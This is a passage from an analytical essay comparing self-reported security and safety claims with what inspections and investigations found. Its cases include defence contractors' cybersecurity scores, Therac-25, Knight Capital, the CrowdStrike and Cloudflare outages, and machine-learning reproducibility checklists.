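If the 25 percent figure held for all contractors, it would limit how many perfect scores could be correct. For example, if 60 percent of contractors had posted 110 (an invented figure), at most 25 of every 60 perfect scores, or about 42 percent, could be correct. But Ellis did not say how many contractors had posted 110, and he compared the inspected companies with everyone in the database, not each company's own score with the inspectors' score. His figures strongly suggest overstatement, but they don't show whether contractors with higher self-scores also did better when inspected, which a buyer choosing between two bidders would want to know.

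The 300 companies were not typical either. DoD (2024), the rule that set up a new certification scheme, reports that 357 organisations were assessed, including the department's largest contractors. The centre chooses them partly by the importance of their work, known threats or incidents, and requests from DoD's leaders. Choosing companies because of an incident would make contractors look worse than they are. Including the largest would probably make them look better, since small firms have less money for security. We can't tell which effect is larger.

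### A perfect score and a score of −170

DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics firm that had two Navy contracts, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024. Both scores are public because the Justice Department pursued the company under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government.

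A difference of that size is hard to explain by an honest disagreement over a few controls. A contractor with a score of −170 has lost 280 points. Lacking every control worth 5 or 3 points would account for 262 of them, so it must also have lacked at least 18 controls worth one point, for a total of at least 76 out of 110. The company's security might have deteriorated in the more than two years between the scores, or the company might have assessed different systems from the ones the inspectors saw, but neither seems likely to explain most of the difference.

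LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, about three quarters of the $682,193 it had received under the contracts. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* announcement alleges that the company knew it was not complying, but nobody has proved this, and the settlement includes no admission of liability. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) suggests that the gap between the scores probably drew the prosecutors' attention, since the settlement papers mention no whistleblower.

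If they are right, the case is not evidence of how reliable a typical self-score is, because prosecutors noticed it for being extreme. The same applies to the five fraud investigations that the inspector general's office had supported by October 2023. All five contractors had failed to find or fix vulnerabilities in time, but they were investigated because someone already suspected them.

### Confusion, cost and the people who sign

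A company can make a false declaration without lying. In 2019 the inspector general found that contracting offices often failed to mark sensitive documents or to tell contractors which kind of sensitive information a contract involved. A company that doesn't know where its sensitive information is can assess the wrong systems and, in good faith, give them the maximum score of 110. Contractors were still complaining about inconsistent marking in September 2026, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

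Other contractors in the 2019 audit knew that they lacked a control and thought they had a good reason. One contractor's system administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, and he believed it was not standard among them. An official at another considered it unnecessary because the company's building was physically secure. Developers often give similar reasons for leaving security out of their code, but these contracts required the control. A third contractor set up multifactor authentication during the audit, so doing so was probably not very difficult for that company.

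The declaration is also the company's, and its engineers may have no say in the score. At the small business without multifactor authentication, the system administrator openly described the gap to the auditors. The technical staff knew about the problem, but the company still held a contract whose terms it did not meet. A false score is therefore poor evidence of whether the engineers are sincere.

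The standard is also hard to meet. Federal News Network reported that the Government Accountability Office found the Pentagon struggling to apply it to its own systems. Some of the contractors' failures were probably due to the difficulty of installing and maintaining the controls rather than indifference to them.

### Third-party assessment and its suspension

In 2019 DoD announced that it would move away from self-attestation. Its replacement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), took effect in stages after years of revision. The 2024 rule sets three levels:

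| Level | Controls | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | The 110 in the standard | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A Level 2 contractor can pass conditionally with 80 percent of the full score if it lacks only certain less important controls, which it must then add within 180 days.

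The first phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program, CMMC, began on 10 November 2025 and mostly required self-assessments. The second would have made third-party assessment compulsory for many contractors a year later. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* that DoD suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026. The self-assessments remained, and Alspach (2026) points out in *CMMC* that contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, so the suspension affected only the independent check.

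The department gave cost as its reason, especially the cost to small firms. It cited Small Business Administration estimates that a small business would spend $593,800 per certification if it needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself (MeriTalk, 2026). If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, roughly two thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor, which suggests that most of it comes from meeting the standard and documenting compliance. A contractor that assesses itself for much less than the estimate may be leaving out some of the work.

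In an audit published in 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department could not verify that only qualified firms were authorised to inspect contractors. The Government Accountability Office warned in March 2026 that DoD had not documented a plan for dealing with a shortage of outside assessors. DoD expected only 135 third-party certifications in the first year, although about 8,350 medium and large organisations would eventually need one.

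By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause. The respondents were largely companies that the assessors would have inspected, so this support is not surprising. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a scheme that relies less on assessments at a single moment. A contractor can pass such an assessment and switch a control off the next month, but a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness. The department's reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Meanwhile, the government still inspects some contractors itself.

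### What contractors think of their own scores

In a survey published in August 2026, Merrill Research asked 302 contractors how much they trusted the scores they had submitted. It ran the survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits if contractors feel unprepared.

| Year | Average self-score | Very or extremely confident that it was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
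| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

Only 67 percent of the contractors said they had submitted a score, so the 2026 confidence figure of 65 percent is based on about 200 people. Sampling error for a group that size is about seven percentage points in either direction, which is too small to explain the fall from 89 percent. The suspension can't have caused the fall either, because it came after the fieldwork, which took place in May according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026).

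Higher scores and lower confidence have at least two possible explanations. Contractors may have raised their scores under pressure to qualify for contracts, knowing that the new figures were generous. Or they may have looked more closely at their own evidence because outside inspections were approaching, and so improved their security but also learned how much they couldn't prove. The survey can't show which is right, because nobody inspected the respondents. If the less confident contractors turned out to have the less accurate scores, asking companies how sure they are would be an easy way to decide whom to inspect first.

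Confidence also seems to depend on the question asked. Kovacs (2026) covers the CyberSheath survey and one by Kiteworks, another vendor, under the headline *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*.

The contractors were frank about some of their shortcomings. They gave themselves an average score of 51, which means a lot was missing, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that only 63 percent claimed to use multifactor authentication and 44 percent vulnerability management. Only 1 percent considered themselves completely ready for certification. The survey's average for 2022 was −25, although Ellis described the scores in the government's own database at about that time as very high. The survey may have reached weaker companies, or contractors may give a researcher a more modest figure than they give a customer. If the second explanation is right, some of the overstatement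 in the official scores is deliberate, since contractors who sincerely believed in their own security should give both the same number.

Of the surveyed contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment, 63 percent said they passed at the first attempt. Ellis found 25 percent of inspected companies fully compliant, but the comparison favours the contractors. They reported their own results and had volunteered before the requirement applied to them, and 97 percent had used an outside firm to prepare. Even so, more than a third did not pass the first time.

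### Payment cards and privacy labels

Every business that handles card payments must meet a common security standard, and approved companies scan merchants' websites for violations. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) tested whether these scans detect violations in online shops. The researchers built a shopping website, BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 vulnerabilities related to the standard on and off, and had scanners examine it as they would any merchant's site.

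None of the six scanners tested fully followed the industry's own scanning guidelines, and merchants could obtain certificates while their sites still had major vulnerabilities. The study's design is strong because the researchers planted the faults themselves and knew what a competent scan should have found, whereas nobody knows what the inspectors missed in the audits of defence contractors.

The researchers also wrote their own lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. About 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The true share was probably higher, because a scan from outside can't detect problems within a merchant's internal network. But not every violation gives a thief a way in, so the figure measures compliance with the standard and only indirectly measures danger to customers.

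A merchant usually pays for its own scan and can choose who does it, so a strict scanning company may lose business to a lenient one. Experiments on auditor independence suggest that such arrangements affect what auditors report, but this study did not test whether they explain the scanners' failures, and the scanners may just not have been very good.

App stores rely solely on developers' own statements for much of what they tell customers about privacy. Since late 2020, Apple has required developers to state on a label what data their apps collect. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps and recorded which internet addresses they contacted when first opened. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, 68.6 percent contacted a known tracking company's address, and about 80 percent contained tracking software.

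These labels were usually wrong, but they still had some predictive value. When first opened, 31 percent of apps labelled as collecting nothing contacted no tracking address, compared with 8.5 percent of apps that declared some data collection. This is the only case here with figures for both how often claims overstated practice and how well they predicted it. A user who preferred apps labelled as collecting nothing would, on average, avoid some tracking.

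An app's contact with a tracking address doesn't prove that its label is false. Apple's definition of collection has exceptions, and a connection may carry no personal data. Developers may also not know what their apps send, because apps often include ready-made components from other companies to show advertisements or report crashes. Many developers could have filled in the label sincerely and still got it wrong. Finding out whether they were lying would require looking at what they did after learning about the traffic.

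### Assessment without a certificate

Companies may be more candid with an assessor when no contract depends on the result. The largest source of such assessments is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which has recorded companies' software security activities since 2008. In *Infiltrating Security into Development*, Weir, Migues and colleagues analysed 322 assessments of 211 companies, covering the work of about 675,000 developers. Two of the four researchers were BSIMM assessors at Synopsys, which sells software security products.

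For each assessment, outside security professionals interview about 20 people at the company, including the head of the software security team, people who carry out security work and people whose jobs it affects. The assessors then decide which of 121 activities the company practises and give it a scorecard that compares it with similar firms but sets no pass mark. The data show little consistent growth in security activity until 2015 and a strong increase after that. They also show that developers tend to take up 12 activities early and together.

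Weir and colleagues call the data objective, and it is better than a survey in which one person describes the whole company. If the security chief says that developers review all their code, an assessor can ask the developers. But the assessors mostly rely on what people tell them, so BSIMM falls between a survey and an inspection. If everyone at a company shares a flattering view of its habits, assessors may hear the same mistake in all 20 interviews.

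BSIMM also covers only companies that already have a software security team and wanted an assessment. Its participants include Microsoft, Visa and PayPal, and are unlikely to include firms that don't care about security. The assessors did not ask companies beforehand which activities they thought they practised, so the data can't show how far a company's own account would have differed from the assessors' findings. The assessors could easily test this by asking the head of security to fill in the scorecard before the interviews.

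## What investigations of software failures found

An audit can show that a company lacks a control, but not whether the omission will ever matter. Investigators start from harm that has already happened and look for the practice that would have prevented it. The better investigations also record what people at the company believed before the failure, which can show whether careless practice went with a sincere belief in safety.

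### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, in late 1982. Hospitals installed 11 of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

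An earlier model, the Therac-20, had circuits and mechanical locks that worked independently of the computer and stopped the beam if something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use.

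The error behind two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, depended on how fast the operator typed. After she entered a prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for changes only while setting the first one. If she typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and corrected it within those eight seconds, the screen showed the correction but the program kept some of the X-ray settings. X-ray treatment uses a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment because a metal filter absorbs most of the beam, but in electron mode the filter is out of the way. AECL later measured a dose of 25,000 rads under these conditions, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment.

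AECL repeatedly told hospitals that this could not happen. In February 1986 it wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. After the first Tyler overdose a month later, AECL staff said they knew of no accidents, although the company had investigated a suspected overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. Leveson and Turner find this odd. The staff may have been lying, or AECL may have been bad at passing on accident reports.

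These assurances also made other people less watchful. After the Hamilton accident, AECL changed a switch mechanism and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Yakima's medical physicist later wrote that, because of the reported improvement, the staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned.

The Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the error. He worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and practised until he could trigger the error at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

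The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using the machine, but it hurt nobody because the independent circuits kept the beam off. The comparison is unusually informative because both machines had the same software error and only one had the safeguard.

Much less is known about how AECL wrote the software. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, and she and Turner had to infer most of the company's development practices from its correspondence. They could learn nothing about the background of the one programmer who wrote the code.

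### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute software malfunction on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

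Knight had stopped using Power Peg, a function of this program, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When 212 customer orders using that switch reached the eighth server on 1 August, it ran Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more, resulting in four million trades.

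Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. It had no written procedures for installing code in this system, although other groups at the firm had them. It installed the new code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that used the code began only on 1 August, so the staged installation was unlikely to reveal the mistake. Engineers trying to fix the problem then removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

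Knight's managers had believed that the firm was well protected. An SEC rule requires brokers to control the risks of automated trading and their chief executives to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed this certificate in March 2012. Because of a drafting error, it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC accepts that he thought he was certifying full compliance. Eight senior employees who signed supporting statements also believed that the firm complied. The SEC examined what the signatories thought and found them sincere, whereas it is unclear whether anyone lied about the false scores of some defence contractors.

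Knight's earlier reviews of its controls help explain their mistake. The compliance department and technical staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal missing ones. Nobody considered what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders.

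Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Microsoft Exchange Online

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of government and private experts, links the hackers to China and blames a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

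When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too.

Companies regularly replace keys to limit the damage if one is stolen. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a large outage. It had not finished building an automatic replacement system, and no alarm warned staff about old keys. As a result, a key that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked in 2023.

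The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had built using a detailed log of who read which mailbox. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid extra. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the department investigated and called Microsoft.

The Cyber Safety Review Board contrasts these events with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all Microsoft staff that, when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Board concludes that the company had drifted away from this principle. That seems a fair judgement of the company, but it isn't evidence that the engineers who looked after the keys were insincere, because the email was 21 years old and Gates had long since left the top job. Microsoft announced a newer pledge, the Secure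 Future Initiative, in November 2023, after the intrusion, so the intrusion can't show whether the company kept that pledge.

The Board also found that other large cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. However, it apparently learned about many of these controls from meetings with the providers, including Google, Amazon and Oracle. It therefore compared what an investigation showed about Microsoft with what Microsoft's rivals said about their own practice. The Board recommended that a government agency verify the providers' practices every year, which would help correct this.

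### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike sells software that detects attacks on computers. On 19 July 2024 it released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the crashes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value there. The software had no check to stop it from trying to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and the attempt crashed Windows.

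CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type by hand, with 12 automated test cases, and with a stress test. But the automated tests accepted anything in the 21st field, and the program that checked new rules before release assumed that the software would supply all 21 values. A single test that required a specific value in each field would probably have exposed the problem.

The company could also have limited the harm by releasing the rules gradually. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how new versions of the main software went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. The detection rules had no such stages. CrowdStrike says it released the July rules because of the earlier tests, its trust in the checking program and the success of previous rules.

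Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made a similar distinction between software and settings. On 18 November 2025 a change to a database doubled the size of a file that helps its servers recognise bots. The file went to the whole network, exceeded a size limit and crashed the program that handles traffic, and most traffic did not recover for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a postmortem the same day with four remedies:

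1. Check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers.
2. Add more switches for turning off features across the network.
3. Stop error reports from overwhelming its systems.
4. Review how the programs that handle traffic respond to errors.

The list did not include gradual release of configuration changes. On 5 December, 17 days later, an engineer's change to turn off an internal testing tool reached the whole network within seconds and triggered an old programming error. The error affected websites accounting for 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. In its second postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) says that after the November outage it had told hundreds of customers directly about plans to stop single updates from causing such widespread damage. It believes the planned changes would have helped, but it had not finished them.

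The second failure therefore came before Cloudflare had kept a promise it made to customers, though that promise was not among the four it first published. The fourth published remedy might also have caught the December error, since it concerned the same kind of program. Seventeen days is a short time to rebuild how a global network receives its settings, so the delay is weak evidence that Cloudflare was insincere. It is more telling that the company kept using the instant system for a change that was not urgent, since the testing tool involved did not affect customers' traffic.

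In its original plan, from December 2025, Cloudflare admitted that it put software through several checks before worldwide release but had not done the same for configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company finished the planned work in April 2026 and now releases most configuration changes gradually.

In four of these five cases, the company already used the missing safeguard elsewhere. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released software in stages, other groups at Knight had written procedures, and AECL had built independent safety circuits into the Therac-20. An engineer at Cloudflare or CrowdStrike could have truthfully said in a survey that the company released software in stages. That answer would not have revealed the danger, because the danger came from changes that the company did not count as software.

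### How often simple tests would have helped

Five famous failures may not be typical. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 user-reported failures from five widely used distributed systems, which spread data or work over many computers. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access.

In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal but then handled it badly. The researchers grouped the failures by how hard the handling mistake would have been to find.

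| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Trivial mistake in handling an error, such as ignoring it | 35% |
| Other mistake that simply running the error-handling code would expose | 23% |
| Error-handling mistake that is harder to find | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

Simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. That figure is based on only 48 cases, so its sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way. Some of the trivial mistakes were handlers that contained only a note to write them later, so the developers who left them evidently knew what careful practice required.

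Cloudflare's two outages fit the same pattern. In November the program crashed instead of rejecting an oversized file, and in December it tried to use a result that didn't exist. CrowdStrike's missing check was a similar error.

Yuan and colleagues already knew which errors had caused trouble, so the tests they had in mind may seem simpler than they would have beforehand. They partly answered this objection by writing a tool that searched programs for three kinds of bad error handling, whether or not the programs had failed. In nine systems, it found 143 bugs and bad practices that developers then confirmed or fixed. All the software was open source, however, and commercial companies may test their error handling more thoroughly or less so.

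Researchers who rely on public incident reports learn less about causes. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, using news stories and postmortems. Upgrades were the most common known cause, at 16 percent, which is consistent with what happened at Knight. But the reports often gave no cause, and companies that explain their outages may differ from those that don't.

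### What postmortems cannot show

Investigators of a failure can describe the practice that was missing, but they seldom know how often the same practice was missing when nothing went wrong. If 80 percent of failed releases and 80 percent of successful ones had no second reviewer, the figures would give no reason to think that review helps. Knight never required a second reviewer for its order program, so many of its uneventful installations presumably lacked one too. The case for review at Knight is instead that a second person comparing the eight servers could have seen that one was different.

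Selection matters even more for the link between belief and practice. Knight's chief executive sincerely believed that his firm complied, but the chief executives of brokers that never had such a failure presumably believed the same about theirs. The failures can only show that sincere belief doesn't guarantee good practice. A researcher would need to inspect both kinds of firm to find out whether it predicts good practice.

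Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who didn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" in the hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. To judge how clear this warning was, an outsider would need to know how many similar emails arrived on ordinary days. The State Department's staff deserve more credit because they followed up an alert that had been wrong before.

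Companies that investigate themselves can also choose what to disclose. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying that its stolen key had been in a file saved after a system crash, and that the hackers had probably taken it from there. It soon found that it had no evidence of such a file. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material", although they might have mattered to its customers, who thought the company knew how the hackers got in.

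Vague wording can conceal a decision without being false. CrowdStrike writes that each detection rule "should be deployed in a staged rollout", but does not say who decided to send the rules to everyone at once, or why. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, identified Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys and the outage that preceded it.

Outside investigations also have limits. The SEC was enforcing a rule, so its order concentrates on breaches of that rule, and Knight settled, so no court tested the findings. Organizations' accounts of their own failures are probably still less reliable, which is a reason for caution about the incident reports that AI companies publish.

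### Whether a good record makes people careless

Several of these organisations had a good record before they failed. Leveson and Turner quote a medical physicist who wondered whether the makers and users of radiotherapy machines had been "spoiled by this success". The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first overdose there.

The Tyler record justified some confidence in the machine, but much less than AECL had. If the machine overdosed an average of one patient in 170, and each patient ran the same risk, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of treating 500 patients without an accident. The record could therefore rule out a very dangerous machine, but it came nowhere near supporting a probability of one in 100 billion.

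CrowdStrike's record was even weaker evidence. It had released four rules of the new type without trouble before July 2024, and it cites those successes as a reason for releasing the next two. But the earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so they would have worked whether or not the fault existed. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, meaning the successes gave no evidence about that fault.

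The best-known theory of how success leads to carelessness comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed and seven astronauts died. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed such joints, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal because nothing bad has followed. In her account, most of those involved were obeying the rules and believed they were being careful.

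One therapist reported that a Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, sometimes gave 40 dose-rate faults in a day. Operators learned to press a key to continue, because the faults had never hurt anyone and their training had taught them that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Tyler, Texas, the operator pressed the key after the first overdose, and the machine fired the beam again.

CrowdStrike fits Vaughan's theory less well. The theory requires people to see a warning sign and explain it away, but CrowdStrike's engineers apparently saw no sign that the 21st value was missing. They were overconfident, though they had not got used to anything abnormal. Knight did have a clear warning, the $7.5 million loss, but responded to it too narrowly.

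An experiment supports the idea that lucky escapes encourage risk-taking. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people whether they would drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. The mission was imaginary, but the experiment avoids the problem of studying only failures because the researchers decided who heard about the lucky escapes.

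Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, criticised Vaughan in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* for attributing to culture what he thought was due to power. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers overruled them. On this view, at least that night, the engineers had not come to accept the danger but lacked the authority to stop the launch.

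Microsoft's decision about its keys seems closer to Perrow's account than to Vaughan's, although nobody has reported that engineers objected. The company stopped replacing the keys after an outage, then put other work ahead of a system to replace them automatically. Reliability problems appear to have prompted the change, rather than gradual neglect in the absence of security problems.

If engineers have come to accept a danger, they will sincerely reassure anyone who asks about it, and an outsider may be more useful. If they see the danger but managers overrule them, a confidential survey might reveal it. Published postmortems rarely help distinguish the two cases. Neither CrowdStrike's preliminary review nor Cloudflare's two outage reports mention whether any engineer had asked for configuration changes to go out gradually before the failures.

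## Reproducibility and documentation in machine learning

Outsiders can check what engineers say about their work only if the engineers recorded what they did. In machine learning, much of this record is public. Researchers publish papers, sometimes with their code and data. Developers who release a trained model often attach a model card, a short document that describes the model's intended uses, evaluation and limitations.

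These records are a loose proxy for safety practice. A hospital that wants to use a model to read scans needs to know whose scans the developers tested it on. If the model card leaves this out, the hospital can't rely on the testing, however good it was. But a missing section shows only that the developers didn't share the information. They may still have tested the model thoroughly, and a team can also document an unsafe model perfectly. Most studies of these records measure practice but not how careful authors think they are. Checklists are a partial exception, because authors state in them what they have done.

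Good documentation seems to help people run other researchers' programs. In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) observed 47 sessions in which participants tried to do this. Better instructions reduced errors, and participants who also had a ready-made computing environment succeeded most often and finished fastest. However, the groups worked with different programs, and the study team had written the better instructions themselves.

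### Repeating published experiments

Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo read 400 papers from the AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI to see whether they documented what another researcher would need to repeat the work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) reports that each paper documented only 20 to 30 percent of the necessary variables.

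Gundersen and Kjensmo chose the variables by judgement and didn't try to repeat the experiments. Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes his attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 64 percent.

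His results suggest that some omissions matter much more than others. He succeeded more often when a paper gave its hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model. Naming the hardware made no significant difference, and neither did releasing the code, though he wasn't using it. A paper can therefore score badly on a list of variables because of omissions that would hardly have hindered anyone.

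The authors' help made the largest difference. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and the last row of this table is calculated from his totals.

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| They replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| They did not reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| Raff did not write to them | 205 | 139 (68%) |

Raff often wrote to authors because something in the paper was unclear or missing, so these papers were probably harder to reproduce than the 205 he didn't ask about. He almost never succeeded without a reply, but with one he succeeded more often than he did on the 205. The replies may not fully explain the difference, since authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer, and Raff admits that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Even so, the authors apparently knew much of what he needed and had left it out of their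 papers.

Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. He recalled that the usual problems were unclear notation, a missing step or a "minor" detail that turned out to matter. An author can easily leave out a step because she already knows it, and honestly believe the paper is complete. Having a stranger try to follow her instructions would probably help more than telling her to care more about reproducibility.

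These results all depend on one man's skills and interests. He had access to a computing cluster but never reproduced a paper that needed one, which limits how far the findings apply to today's largest models.

Published scores also seem too high on average. Momeni and colleagues cite an analysis in which 14 percent of repeated scores matched the originals exactly and 59 percent of attempts gave worse performance. If both figures describe the same comparisons, about 27 percent were better. Random variation should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, so authors may be reporting their luckiest run. Inventors may also get better results from their methods than other researchers do.

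### What authors claim on checklists

In 2019, NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist for all submissions and a policy encouraging authors to share code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors said they had clearly described the model or algorithm in about 97 percent of submissions and defined the statistics they reported in 87 percent. For 36 percent of submissions, however, they answered that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply. Only 9 percent of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36 percent must have included experiments.

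*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) reports that 38.8 percent of authors said they had provided code with their submission. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those papers, or 27.7 percent of the total, an overstatement of 11 percentage points.

Some of the unconfirmed claims were probably true, since reviewers can overlook a link. Other authors may have meant that they would release the code later, as comments on a similar checklist show some did. To measure how well the claim predicted that code was available, we would also need to know how often reviewers found code from authors who had answered no. If they almost never did, a yes was very informative despite the overstatement.

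Magnusson and colleagues studied 10,405 anonymous responses to that similar checklist, which four conferences on natural language processing (NLP) used in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted, but 664 submissions with a yes to every question had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Authors had to complete the form to submit, and the researchers suspect that some ticked every box to get past it, though they can't tell which ones did. Still, a perfect set of answers may be a reason to look more closely, as may a perfect self-score from a defence contractor.

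It is less clear whether the checklists improved anything. At NeurIPS, fewer than half of accepted papers included code in their final version in 2018, compared with 74.4 percent in 2019. *REFORMS* (2023), which proposes a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, gives a figure similar to the 2019 one for papers as submitted, but only about 40 percent claimed to have code at that stage. NeurIPS introduced the checklist and the code policy in the same year, so we can't separate their effects, and Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

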